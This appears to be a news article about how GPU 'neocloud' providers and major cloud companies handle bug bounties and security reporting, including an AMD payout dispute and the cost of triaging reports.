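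Many of these companies started in other businesses, such as bitcoin mining and web hosting, where a customer's data was worth less or there were no customers. One in five connects to the rest of the internet through a single company. Omdia, which sells telecommunications research and advice, has an interest in finding networks that need improvement, but anyone can check a provider's internet connections.

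Bug bounties are a cheap way to get security work done without hiring. A company pays outsiders who privately report flaws, usually paying more for serious ones. Nanos and colleagues know of only one neocloud that does this, Together, which runs its program through the bounty platform HackerOne. The others at most publish an address for reports.

The large clouds do better, though unevenly. Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud pay six-figure sums for reports of the worst flaws and hold hacking events with prize pools of more than $100,000. Microsoft reported in November 2025 that it had awarded $17 million to encourage responsible reporting, and participants in an earlier contest found 180 flaws in its cloud and AI products. Amazon and Oracle accept reports and publish their rules, but Nanos and colleagues accuse both of having "decided to cheap out" on payment. All four companies promise not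 to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, which matters to anyone probing a company's systems without a contract.

Chipmakers can also be stingy. Nanos and colleagues report that AMD refused to pay a researcher $10,000 for an attack that ran code on its customers' systems. AMD had changed its rules after he found it to exclude that type of attack, and it asked him to keep quiet for 124 days instead of the standard 90. Researchers who hear about such cases may sell their next finding to someone else or publish it.

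A company that offers a bounty still needs a security team to read the reports, separate the real ones from the many that are wrong, and fix the flaws. AI has made this work harder by flooding maintainers with reports. A neocloud with no one to do it would be paying for reports of flaws it couldn't fix. For a neocloud that has the staff, a $10,000 reward for a proven way to get from one tenant's servers into another's is about what a 1,024-GPU cluster earns in an hour.
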